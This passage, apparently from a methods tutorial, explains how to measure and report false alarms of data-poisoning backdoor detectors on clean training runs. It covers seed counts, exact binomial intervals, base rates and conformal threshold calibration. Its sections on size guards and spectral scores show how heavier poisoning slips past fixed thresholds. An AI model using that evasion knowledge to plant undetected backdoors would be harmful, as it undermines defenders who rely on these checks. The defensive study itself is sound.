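| 4 | 46.0% | 46.1% | 46.0% | 45.9% |

The row averages have a standard deviation of about 6 points, while the standard deviation within a row is typically 0.3 points. Training therefore causes nearly all the variation in the minority share, and more k-means restarts would not prevent the alarms with training seeds 0 and 1.

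Training seed 3 is the exception. K-means seems to reach one of two splits, at about 36% and 35%, depending on its starting point, and the detector flags about 1,740 images for one split and none for the other. Many restarts would help because k-means would consistently return the split with the lower total squared distance. If the two totals are almost equal, the choice between the splits is arbitrary and the tester should report both.

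A clustering seed has no consistent effect across rows, so averaging down the columns would be a mistake. Seed 2, for example, produces the same random numbers in every row, but the detector applies them to different activations.

If the tester had saved only the flags, the table would show four for training seed 0, four for seed 1, two for seed 3 and none for the others. Seed 3 would look like the most unstable network, although its shares vary by only 1.3 points. Seeds 2 and 4 would look identical, although one is much closer to the guard. Because a small change in the share can decide whether a class is flagged, the tester should record the minority share of every class in every run, whether or not the detector flags it.

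### Comparing the flagged images

Two runs can flag the same number of images without flagging the same ones. The Jaccard overlap of two flagged sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of images in both divided by the number in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score runs from 0 (no shared images) to 1 (identical sets). The program must save each image's position in the original dataset, because its position in the shuffled data changes with the seed.

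Some overlap occurs by chance. If each run independently flags a random share $p$ of the images, the runs share about $p^2$ of the dataset and together cover $2p - p^2$ of it, so the expected overlap is

$$J_{\text{chance}} \approx \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

| Share flagged in each run | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.5% |
| 15% | 8.1% |
| 35% | 21.2% |
| 50% | 33.3% |

Suppose spectral signatures flags 15% of CIFAR-10, or 7,500 images, in each of two runs. An overlap of 8% is no more than random selections would produce, so the flags depend on the particular network. An overlap of 50% means that the runs share 5,000 images, two thirds of each set. Most of the flags then come from something in the images that both networks respond to, and the checks for subgroups, copies and wrong labels are worth doing. Networks with the same architecture may share a weakness, so a high overlap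 is better evidence about the images if it persists with a different architecture.

With clustering detectors, the overlap expected by chance depends on whether both runs flagged the same class. If Tamang's two alarms had come from the same class, they would have shared about 519 images by chance, an overlap of 19%. A tester who compared this with the 1.6% expected for random selections from the whole dataset could mistake agreement on the class for strong agreement on particular images. Unequal alarm sizes also limit the overlap, which would be only 87% even if all 1,499 images from one alarm were among the 1,731 from the other.

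Runs without an alarm have no flagged set, so the tester should compare the minority clusters before applying the guard. A run that splits a class 36/64 may have separated the same images as a run that splits it 34/66. When a split is close to even, the minority cluster in one run may correspond to the majority cluster in another. The tester can compute the minority cluster's overlap with each of the other run's two clusters and keep the higher value, which also raises the overlap expected by chance.

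With many runs, counting how often each image is flagged is simpler than comparing every pair of runs. If ten runs each flagged a random 15% of the CIFAR-10 training set, about 490 images would be flagged in five or more runs, and almost certainly none in all ten. If several thousand images are flagged in five or more runs, the detector is responding to the images themselves, regardless of the seed.

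## Deciding how many runs are needed and reporting the result

A clean training run gives one answer to the question of whether a detector raises a false alarm, however many images the dataset contains. Testers who count images instead of runs get far too much precision. When Tamang trained with seed 0, activation clustering flagged 1,731 of 50,000 clean images, and the textbook formula for a proportion gives this 95% interval:

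$$3.46\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.0346 \times 0.9654}{50{,}000}} \;=\; 3.46\% \pm 0.16\%$$

Of the other four seeds, seed 1 gave a rate of 3.00% and seeds 2, 3 and 4 gave zero, all below the range of 3.30% to 3.62%.

### Why the run is the unit of replication

The formula assumes that each of the 50,000 images is flagged independently. Activation clustering flags whole clusters, so all 1,731 flags may come from one decision about one class. A new seed also produces a new network and new clusters, and the interval doesn't include the variation this causes.

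The unit of replication is whatever an experimenter has to repeat to get a new independent result. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses one training run from one seed as the unit, and treats the copies of the network saved during that run as repeated measurements of that unit. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends reducing each run to a single number and doing all the statistics on those numbers. It describes a huge set of measurements from a single run as "one experimental unit, observed a million times".

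The image-level formula greatly underestimates how much the false-positive rate varies between the five CIFAR-10 runs. The average rate is 1.29%. If each image had an independent 1.29% chance of being flagged, the standard deviation between runs would be about 0.05 points. The actual standard deviation is 1.78 points, about 35 times as large. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of independent observations, each run of 50,000 images provides about as much information as 50,000/35², or roughly 40, independent images. Five runs are too few to estimate this effective sample size well, but the estimate would have to be more than a thousand times too low for the image-level interval to be right.

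The right unit also depends on the claim. Five seeds on CIFAR-10 can support a claim about new training runs on CIFAR-10. For a claim about clean datasets in general, each dataset is one unit, and Tamang tested two.

### What the mean and standard deviation hide

Most papers would summarise the five rates as 1.29 ± 1.78%, which would mislead readers into expecting runs scattered around 1.3%, mostly between −0.5% and 3.1%. A false-positive rate can't be negative, and the highest of the five is above this range. The 1.78% also depends on a convention, because dividing the sum of squared deviations by five instead of four gives a standard deviation of 1.59%.

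Two numbers describe these runs better, and their product is the mean:

$$\text{mean FPR} = \text{run-level false-alarm rate} \times \text{mean FPR in runs with an alarm}$$

Here the run-level rate is 40% and the average alarm covers 3.23% of the dataset, so the average share flagged across all runs is 1.29%. With only five runs, a tester can also list all five counts.

A mean and standard deviation work well for a detector such as STRIP, which flags a similar number of images in every run. One run is enough to establish the false-positive rate of a detector that removes a fixed quota.

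### An interval for the run-level rate

If runs are independent and each has the same chance of an alarm, the number of alarms follows a binomial distribution, as the number of heads does in a series of tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called the exact interval, uses this distribution directly. For $x$ alarms in $n$ runs, its 95% limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$P(X \ge x \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le x \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

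Two alarms in five runs give a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 85% for the false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 5%, two or more alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 85%, two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Tamang's data are therefore compatible with a detector that rarely raises a false alarm on clean CIFAR-10 and with one that does so in most runs.

Counting each class in each run separately doesn't narrow the estimate much. If one class caused each alarm, two of 50 class-runs had an alarm, and the exact interval is 0.5% to 14%. But an analyst has to respond if any of the ten classes raises an alarm. Even if the classes in a run were independent, which they are not, converting those limits into rates for whole runs would give 5% to 77%.

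Statisticians disagree about whether to use the exact interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" because it contains the true rate more often than its stated 95%, and so is wider than it needs to be. For 40 trials or fewer, they recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval instead. The Wilson interval for two alarms in five is 12% to 77%.

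They agree that the textbook formula is unsafe. For two alarms in five runs, it gives an interval of −3% to 83%. For none in five, it gives an interval of zero width, even though five runs without an alarm don't prove that alarms never happen. More data does not reliably fix the formula. In one of Brown and colleagues' examples, where the true rate is 0.5%, the textbook 95% interval contains that rate 94.5% of the time with 591 trials but only 79.2% with 592.

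The exact interval suits clean controls because the most harmful mistake there is an upper limit that is too low. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) points out that the exact interval's true coverage never drops below the stated level. The choice of interval also matters less when no run raises an alarm. Brown and colleagues found that the Jeffreys interval's upper limit is too low in that case, so their modified version uses the exact limit instead.

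### What silent runs can prove

When no run raises an alarm, a tester usually wants only an upper limit. If the true rate is $\pi$, the chance that $n$ runs are all silent is $(1-\pi)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

$$\pi_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect. They warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. These figures show that the same warning applies to detectors.

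| Clean runs, all silent | 95% upper limit on the run-level rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 40% | Chance of this result if the true rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 22% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 8% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.6% | 35% |
| 29 | 9.8% | almost 0 | 5% |
| 59 | 5.0% | almost 0 | 0.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If a detector's false-alarm rate were 40%, three runs, the number Qi and colleagues used, would produce no false alarms about one time in five. Tamang's five runs on chest X-rays produced none, which is compatible with a rate as high as 45%. If SCR's ten runs on clean CIFAR-10 produced no false alarms, its rate could be as high as 26%.

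With only a few runs, the alarm rate is also very uncertain when every run raises an alarm. Activation clustering appears to have flagged images in all three of Qi and colleagues' clean CIFAR-10 runs. The exact interval for three out of three is 29% to 100%, which overlaps widely with the interval of 5% to 85% from Tamang's five runs. The underlying rate may therefore be the same in both studies, although their results look quite different.

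### Choosing the number of runs

Solving the same formula for $n$ gives the number of silent runs needed to show that the rate is below a chosen value $\pi_0$:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - \pi_0)}$$

Showing that the rate is below 10% requires 29 runs, below 5% requires 59 and below 1% requires 299, or roughly $3/\pi_0$ runs for a limit of $\pi_0$. At Qi and colleagues' 77 minutes per CIFAR-10 run, this would take about 37 hours, 76 hours and 16 days on one graphics card.

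General advice on seeds is less demanding. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* gives ten seeds as a practical minimum and 30 as comfortable. Ten may be enough to estimate the average of a metric that varies moderately between runs, but a false alarm is a yes-or-no event, and ten runs without one can't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in four.

A plan of 29 runs shows that the rate is below 10% only if no run raises an alarm. A detector with a true rate of 2% would pass this test only 56% of the time ($0.98^{29}$). A tester can allow for an occasional alarm by planning more runs. At most one alarm in 46 runs, or at most two in 61, also shows that the rate is below 10%. The same detector would pass the 46-run test 77% of the time and the 61-run test 88% of the time.

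The tester has to choose one of these plans before starting. Someone who sees an alarm in the first 29 runs, extends the test to 46, and then extends it again to 61 has three chances to pass, so the 95% confidence level no longer holds. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in simulated grid worlds, avoided this by setting the three pilot seeds and the rule for drawing another 27 in a plan file before any run.

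### Comparing two detectors

Suppose a second detector raises no alarm in five clean runs, while activation clustering raises an alarm in two of five. This is weak evidence that the second detector is better. If the two detectors were equally likely to raise an alarm and two of the ten runs had an alarm, both alarms would come from the same detector 44% of the time.

Small groups of runs can differ a lot even when only the seed changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, with identical settings and different seeds. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). For a detector with a true run-level rate of 40%, two laboratories that each ran five seeds would report counts at least two alarms apart about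 a third of the time.

By the usual approximate formula, a tester needs about 32 runs of each detector to have an 80% chance of telling a detector that raises false alarms in 40% of runs from one that does so in 10%. Both detectors can examine the same 32 trained networks, so a comparison doesn't double the training. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number of seeds for comparing two algorithms, and warn that tests give misleading error rates when the data break their assumptions. False-positive rates like Tamang's, three zeros and two values near 3%, are far from the bell curve that a t-test assumes when there are so few runs. Comparing how many runs of each detector raised a false alarm avoids this problem.

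### When training costs too much

Some networks take days to train, so even ten runs are impractical. The tester can try to learn more from each run or replace some runs with a method that needs less compute.

The smaller cluster's share of a class is more informative than whether the detector flagged the class. Suppose the smaller cluster holds 41%, 43%, 40%, 44% and 42% of a class in five runs, and the guard is 35%. If the shares follow a bell curve, the chance that the next run falls below the guard is about 0.8%. Knowing only that the detector stayed silent in all five runs would allow a false-positive rate of up to 45%. But the bell curve is a strong assumption, because k-means can switch from one kind of split to another, for example from separating close-ups to separating SUVs, and the share would then jump. The 0.8% is therefore a reason to worry less about this class, not a measured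 rate.

**More clusterings.** *Memory or a Clock?* separates differences between training seeds from the noise that remains when the same trained network repeats the same test. The same separation shows how to spend a computing budget. If the minority share has a standard deviation of $\sigma_t$ between networks and $\sigma_c$ between repeated clusterings of one network, the average over $n$ networks with $r$ clusterings each has variance

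$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{n\,r}$$

In the invented table of training and clustering seeds in the previous section, $\sigma_t$ was about 6 points and $\sigma_c$ about 0.3. Five networks with four clusterings each give a standard error of 2.7 points, which is still 2.7 with 400 clusterings each. Twenty networks with one clustering each reduce it to 1.3 points.

A tester could train 30 small networks and assume that the large one behaves similarly. Qi and colleagues point out that a defender can clean a dataset with a light network such as ResNet18 and then train any other network on the result. If the defender always runs the detector on the small network, the tester doesn't need that assumption, because a clean control with the small network measures the relevant false-positive rate directly.

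Transferring a rate from one network to another is riskier. Qi and colleagues found that the same attack separated much more clearly in one network than in a smaller one, and clean subgroups may behave the same way. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, ran activation clustering on three code-writing models trained on unpoisoned data. With no poison present, the detector's accuracy is the share of examples it does not flag, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

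| Model | Compression | Clustering | Accuracy on clean data | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | t-SNE | k-means | 0.39 | 61% |
| AST-T5 | PCA | k-means | 0.45 | 55% |
| CodeT5+ | PCA | agglomerative | 0.99 | 1% |

Two of these rates come from the same model and differ only in how the detector compressed and clustered its activations. A proxy control therefore has to copy the whole detector, and even then its rate may depend on the model. Improta gives one figure for each combination, so the seed could explain part of the spread. Spectral signatures had an accuracy of 0.90 with all three models, as it would if it flagged a fixed 10% of the examples.

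To check whether small networks can stand in for large ones, a tester can train a few of each size and compare the minority shares class by class. If "automobile" splits 36/64 in the large networks and 47/53 in the small ones, the tester can't use the small networks to estimate how often the detector would raise an alarm on the large ones.

**Saved checkpoints.** Many training programs save a copy of the network at intervals, and running the detector on ten such copies costs almost nothing. But the copies share their starting weights and most of their training history, so their results are likely to be similar. If $m$ checkpoints have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they are worth about

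$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Ten checkpoints with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Early checkpoints have a further problem, since they come from a less trained network than the one the defender will use. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* handles the correlation by grouping checkpoints by run when calculating errors, which keeps the extra measurements without counting them as new runs.

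Checkpoints are more useful for showing how close a class is to the guard. If the detector flags "automobile" at passes 180 and 190 but not at 200, the class is near the guard, and a tester who checked only the final network would have recorded a clean result.

### How often a flag is right

Even a well-measured false-positive rate means little without an estimate of how many images are poisoned. If an attacker has poisoned 50 of 50,000 images, a detector that catches all 50 with a false-positive rate of 3% also flags about 1,499 of the 49,950 clean images, so only about 3% of its flags are right. With the same detector, 25% of the flags would be right if 500 images were poisoned, and 79% if 5,000 were.

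When a detector flags whole clusters, the flagged images may be easier to handle than these percentages suggest. An analyst would have one group of 50 images and another of about 1,500, and checking a small sample from each might be enough to tell which is poisoned. If the detector scores images one by one, the analyst may have to check all 1,549.

The same calculation applies to whole datasets. If a share $\pi$ of datasets is poisoned, the detector raises an alarm on a share $d$ of those, and it raises one on a share $a$ of clean datasets, then

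$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1 - \pi)\,a}$$

If 1% of datasets are poisoned, the detector never misses a poisoned dataset, and 40% of clean runs raise an alarm, the chance that an alarm is right is 0.01/0.406, or about 2.5%. This table gives the chance for other values, again assuming perfect detection.

| Poisoned datasets | 40% of clean runs raise an alarm | 10% | 1% |
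|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22% | 53% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.5% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.25% | 1% | 9% |

If one dataset in 100 is poisoned, the run-level false-positive rate must be about 1% for half of the alarms to be correct. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs on clean data without an alarm. Nobody knows what share of datasets is poisoned, so a tester should report the result for several plausible shares.

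A detector that raises no alarm is usually right, because most datasets are clean, so even a poor detector can look reliable. Activation clustering raised an alarm in two of Tamang's five CIFAR-10 runs on clean data, but in none of the five runs at a poisoning rate of 10%. If those were the true rates and one dataset in 100 carried such an attack, the absence of an alarm would raise the probability of poisoning from 1% to 1.7%. Five runs of each kind are too few to establish that the detector raises fewer alarms on poisoned data, but the absence of an alarm from it is clearly no evidence against so heavy an attack.

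### The same error in security research

People tend to ignore how rare an event is when they judge an alarm, an error called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) analyzed this error for software that detects computer break-ins. He imagined a site with a few dozen users and one security officer that produces a million log records a day. At ten records per event, that is 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

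A detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 raises about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms are correct. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms are correct. The detection rate matters much less. If the detector with the 1 in 100,000 rate caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms would still be correct. Axelsson also cites research on operators in power stations and factories suggesting that people stop trusting a system well before half of its alarms are false.

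Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012) quote Axelsson's advice to measure false alarms against the expected number of intrusions rather than the largest possible number of false alarms. For the dataset with 50 poisoned images, this means reporting about 30 false flags per poisoned image, which is more informative than a false-positive rate of 3%.

The problem has persisted. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most intrusion detectors based on machine learning still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and judged the base-rate fallacy to be fully present in 10% of the papers. When they surveyed the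 papers' researchers, 77% of the 49 who replied agreed that the fallacy occurs frequently in the field, and 46% thought it easy to avoid.

Arp and colleagues recommend reporting precision and discussing false positives in relation to the number of harmless cases, so that readers can see how much work the false alarms create. They also warn that precision is misleading when a test contains a higher proportion of attacks than the real world does. Poisoning papers often test rates of 1% to 10%, at which a 3% FPR looks tolerable. Real attacks may use lower rates, since an attacker who can install a backdoor with 250 images, as Tran, Li and Mądry did, has no reason to use 5,000.

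### Choosing seeds and thresholds in the open

A reader can interpret a clean control only if the tester reports every run. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, found that seeds with much better or worse accuracy than average are surprisingly easy to find, even when most seeds give similar results. Picard also notes that computer-vision papers commonly report a single run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* describes a related habit in deep reinforcement learning, where researchers run several trials and report only the best.

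Selective reporting is especially effective when the clean control has few runs. If the true run-level false-positive rate is 40%, a tester who repeats a three-seed control up to five times, stopping when no run produces a false positive, has a 70% chance of getting a result that looks the same as an honest one when published.

Picking a good seed doesn't produce a better method either. Jordan found CIFAR-10 seeds that reached more than 95% test accuracy, against an average of 94.42%. To see whether these networks were better, Jordan compared their accuracy on two separate halves of the test data. After long training, accuracy on one half barely predicted accuracy on the other, so the lucky seeds had mostly suited particular test images. Similarly, a seed that gives no false alarms on one clean dataset is unlikely to prevent them for a defender who trains on different data.

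A tester should also report each threshold, the data used to choose it, and whether they chose it before or after the clean runs. Arp and colleagues often could not tell whether researchers had tuned their settings on the test data, because the papers did not describe the tuning.

### A reporting list, filled in for the 2026 study

This table lists what to report for a clean control and whether Tamang reported it for the CIFAR-10 runs. The study does better than most because it gives the count for every seed and leaves none out.

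| What to report | What the study gives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every seed's count | 1,731, 1,499, 0, 0 and 0 of 50,000 images | Nothing |
| Counts per class | None | How many flags each of the ten classes had with seeds 0 and 1 |
| Thresholds and how the tester chose them | A 35% size guard, the software's default, and the reason for having a guard | The reason for setting it at 35% |
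| Minority shares before the guard | None | All 50 shares, including those from the silent runs |
| Run-level rate with an interval | Alarms with two of five seeds | The interval, 5% to 85% |
| Overlap of flagged sets | None | The overlap between seeds 0 and 1, with the overlap expected by chance |
| Seeds, with none dropped or selected | Seeds 0 to 4, all included in the averages | A statement that the choice of seeds came before the first run |
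| False flags relative to expected poison | A warning about a 3% false-alarm rate | An expected amount of poison to compare it with |

Tamang also kept the PneumoniaMNIST run with unusually low accuracy and explained how it affected the average. Many researchers would have treated that run as a failure and repeated it with another seed. Tamang is unlikely to have selected seeds for their results, because they are the consecutive numbers 0 to 4, though Tamang doesn't state when they were chosen.

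A paper could report the main result in a short paragraph: "With the software's default 35% guard, activation clustering raised a false alarm in two of five clean CIFAR-10 training runs (40%, exact 95% interval 5% to 85%). It flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of 50,000 images in those runs and none in the other three. We used seeds 0 to 4 and excluded no run."

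## Setting thresholds to limit false alarms

A detector that raises a false alarm in two of five clean runs is of little use to most defenders. With a stricter threshold, it raises fewer false alarms but misses more poison, and an attacker who adds enough poisoned images can escape some fixed thresholds.

### Moving the size guard

In a poisoned class, the minority cluster's share depends on the attack and on the size of the class. If $p$ is the number of poisoned images as a share of the dataset, and $q$ is the target class's share of the dataset before the attack, poison makes up

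$$\frac{p}{q + p}$$

of the class afterwards. Each CIFAR-10 class has $q = 0.1$, so an attack at 10% fills half of the target class. This is the attack that escaped Tamang's 35% guard in all five runs.

Tamang suggests that k-means split the airplane class into roughly its poisoned and clean halves, and that the guard then discarded the split because neither half was small enough. A diagnostic script confirmed the poisoned share and the absence of flags, but Tamang did not inspect the clusters, so it is unknown whether k-means separated the poison. The chest X-ray results make this plausible. In a 10% attack, poisoned images made up 28% of the normal class, which is below the guard's limit, and the detector flagged almost all of them and no clean images.

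Raising the guard to 50% would be risky even if this explanation is right. The detector flags the smaller cluster, and when the two clusters are about the same size, either could be smaller by chance. The detector could then remove 5,000 clean airplane images and keep the poisoned ones.

If k-means separates the poison cleanly, a guard of $\tau$ can flag it only when $p \le \tau q/(1-\tau)$. The table applies this formula to CIFAR-10. Its last column assumes that a single class caused each of the two clean alarms.

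| Size guard | Largest attack it can flag | Alarms in the five clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,667 images (3.3% of the dataset) | 0 |
| 29% | 2,042 images (4.1%) | 0 |
| 34% | 2,576 images (5.2%) | 1 |
| 35% | 2,692 images (5.4%) | 2 |
| 45% | 4,091 images (8.2%) | at least 2 |

No fixed guard could have avoided both clean alarms and caught the 5% attack. Avoiding the alarms would have required a guard below 30%, but the attack filled a third of the class, so a guard that low would have missed it. The 35% guard caught it almost completely. If more than one class caused an alarm, the clusters were even smaller, and the guard would have to be lower still.

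An attacker needs fewer poisoned images to exceed the guard in a small class. An average GTSRB class has about 912 images, so 492 poisoned images, 1.3% of the dataset, are enough to exceed a 35% guard.

A light attack on a large class causes the opposite problem. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested activation clustering on handwritten digits after shrinking nine of the ten classes. The attack relabelled images from the small classes as the large one. When the large class was twice the size of the others, the detector caught 61.8% of the poison and flagged 10.4% of clean images. When it was 200 times the size, both rates fell to 0.1%. The false-positive rate fell only because the detector had almost stopped flagging anything. Separating a tiny group barely reduces the k-means objective, so the poison probably never formed its own cluster, in which case no choice of guard would recover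 it.

### Why the spectral score failed on the same attack

The attack that escaped the guard also defeated spectral signatures, which has no guard. Tamang measured the spectral score by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC fell from 0.934 at 1% poisoning to 0.811 at 5% and 0.545 at 10%. Tamang does not explain the failure and lists it as an open question.

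The detector squares each image's distance from the class mean. The mean lies further from the smaller of the two groups, clean or poisoned, so that group scores higher. If poison makes up a share $s$ of the class, a typical poisoned image scores $((1-s)/s)^2$ times as high as a typical clean one. This ratio is 100 at 1% poisoning, where $s$ is 1/11, and 4 at 5%, where $s$ is 1/3. At 10%, half the class is poisoned and the ratio is 1.

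The way Tamang compares classes also lowers the AUROC. Each score becomes a rank within its class, so if a third of a class is poisoned, even a perfect detector spreads the poisoned images over the top third of the ranks. The most unusual images in the clean classes rank equally high. If $s$ is the poisoned share of the class and $w$ is the share of all clean images that belong to other classes, the best possible AUROC is $1 - ws/2$.

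| Data | Poison share of the class | Best possible AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% poison | 3.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| X-rays, 5% poison | 16.2% | 0.941 | 0.940 |
| X-rays, 10% poison | 28.0% | 0.900 | 0.894 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% poison | 9.1% | 0.959 | 0.934 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% poison | 33.3% | 0.851 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-10, 10% poison | 50.0% | 0.778 | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the spectral score ranked the poison almost perfectly within its class, and the conversion to ranks accounts for nearly all of the decline. On CIFAR-10 at 10%, the conversion accounts for less than half of the decline. A tester could check the geometric explanation by plotting the images' unsquared positions along the leading direction. If the explanation is right, the poisoned and clean images will form two groups on opposite sides of the mean.

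### Calibrating on trusted images

A defender with some trusted images can set the threshold from their scores. Suppose the detector gives every image a score, with high scores suspicious. The defender scores $n$ trusted images, sorts them from highest to lowest, and uses the $k$-th highest score as the threshold, where

$$k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor, \qquad \Pr(\text{flag a clean image}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

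Here $\alpha$ is the target false-positive rate and the brackets mean rounding down. With 1,000 trusted images and a target of 1%, $\alpha(n+1)$ is 10.01, so the threshold is the tenth-highest score. If a new clean image resembles the trusted ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. The detector flags it if it lands in the top ten, which happens with probability 10/1,001, just under 1%.

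This method, conformal calibration, makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, and a 1% target needs at least 99 trusted images. The 1% is an average over all the trusted sets the defender might draw. For 95% of sets of 1,000 images, the true false-positive rate would lie between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

Xian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*, give a stronger guarantee, which holds for the defender's own trusted set with probability $1-\delta$. Their threshold $\lambda$ is higher, so that the share of trusted images scoring below it is

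$$\hat{F}(\lambda) = 1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 trusted images and $\delta = 5\%$, the square root adds a margin of 4.3 percentage points. With a target of 5%, only 0.7% of the trusted images then score above the threshold, so the detector flags far fewer clean images than the target allows and misses poison that a looser threshold would catch. A target of 1% is smaller than the margin, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and the method uses the highest trusted score as its threshold. To guarantee 1%, the defender would need more than 18,000 trusted images.

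Xian and colleagues tested their method with 1,000 trusted images against ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, ten times each, and the measured false-positive rates matched the theoretical limit. But they plotted targets from 0 to 1, a scale on which a difference of a few percentage points is hard to see, so the result is weak evidence that the match holds for a target near 1%.

A threshold that limits false positives does not limit how much poison the detector misses. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.92 under every attack, but on traffic-sign images it fell to 0.76 under one attack and 0.71 under another. Xian and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee a detection rate without assumptions about what the poison looks like.

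### Why training images can break the guarantee

Conformal calibration requires the trusted images and the clean images under test to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probability of any pattern of scores. Xian and colleagues can plausibly meet this condition because their detector screens new inputs to a finished network, which has trained on neither group. The condition is harder to meet when a defender cleans a training set, because the network has already fitted the images under test but not the trusted ones.

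RPP, the detector that Lin and colleagues propose, gives some idea of how large the effect might be. It adds random noise to an image several times and measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change:

$$\tilde{\Delta}P(x) = \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lVert p(x) - p(x + \epsilon_j) \rVert_\infty$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for image $x$, $\epsilon_j$ is random noise, and the double bars with $\infty$ mean the largest change in any class. Lin and colleagues use $J = 3$. A trigger tends to keep the prediction stable, so low scores are suspicious and the threshold is set near the low end of the trusted images' scores. With $n = 100$ trusted images and a target of $\alpha = 5\%$, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. The stated limit on the false-positive rate is $\alpha + 1/(n+1)$, or about 6%.

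Lin and colleagues tested that limit on 1,000 held-out clean CIFAR-10 images. They calibrated on 100, measured the false-positive rate on the rest and repeated this 300 times. The rates were between 4.0% and 5.5%, depending on how imbalanced the training classes were. On the CIFAR-10 training sets that RPP was meant to clean, the rates ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%.

Imbalance doesn't explain the whole gap. On balanced CIFAR-10, RPP's false-positive rate exceeded 6% under seven of ten attacks and reached 19.6% under one. A plausible cause is that a network predicts the images it has trained on more confidently, so noise changes those predictions less and the images look more like poison. Lin and colleagues do not test this. All these rates come from poisoned datasets, so RPP's rate on a clean training set is unknown.

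The held-out false-positive rates also look too low to be 95th percentiles over the 300 repetitions, as Lin and colleagues describe them. They look more like averages. With only 100 trusted images, the true rate varies a lot from one trusted set to another, and its 95th percentile should be about 10%. Even with exchangeable images, about 44% of such trusted sets would produce a true rate above 6%.

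A defender can restore exchangeability by treating the trusted and suspect images alike. One way is to add the trusted images to the training set, so that the network fits them too. The trusted images must then be a random sample of the same kind of data, with the same mix of classes. Another way is to train on half of the suspect data, score the other half, then swap the halves and repeat. Neither network trains on the images it scores, but this takes two training runs, and each network learns from only half of the poison, so a weak backdoor might not form.

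The way a score is computed can also break the condition. SCR sets the direction for its scores using the suspect images alone, which is why its 1% threshold flagged about half of the clean images when Yang and colleagues applied it to every class. When SCR scores a trusted image, it avoids a related bias by leaving that image out of the mixture of trusted images that serves as the substitute. Otherwise the image could be reconstructed perfectly from itself, and its score would be too low.

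Even a perfectly calibrated 1% threshold flags about 500 of 50,000 clean images in every run, so the run-level false-alarm rate is 100% if any flagged image counts as an alarm. The threshold also controls only the average rate over all clean images. Lin and colleagues warn that unrepresentative trusted images can produce uneven rates across classes, so one class could lose 10% of its images while the others lose almost none.

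### Calibrating on clean runs

To control the run-level rate, a defender has to calibrate on whole runs. This needs a trusted dataset of the same kind, such as an earlier version collected under closer supervision. The defender trains several networks on this dataset with different seeds and records the smallest minority share among the classes in each run.

The conformal argument then applies to runs instead of images. With 19 clean runs, the defender sets the guard just below the smallest of the 19 recorded shares. A new clean run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of falling below the guard. Reducing that chance to 1% requires 99 clean runs. At Qi and colleagues' 77 minutes per run, 19 runs take about one day and 99 take more than five days.

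As with trusted images, the 5% is an average. At 95% confidence, the upper limit for the particular guard the defender chose is about 15%, so a defender who needs firmer assurance has to train more networks.

Using the smallest share in each run avoids a problem that arises when the defender sets thresholds class by class. If each of ten classes has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the classes are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is

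$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

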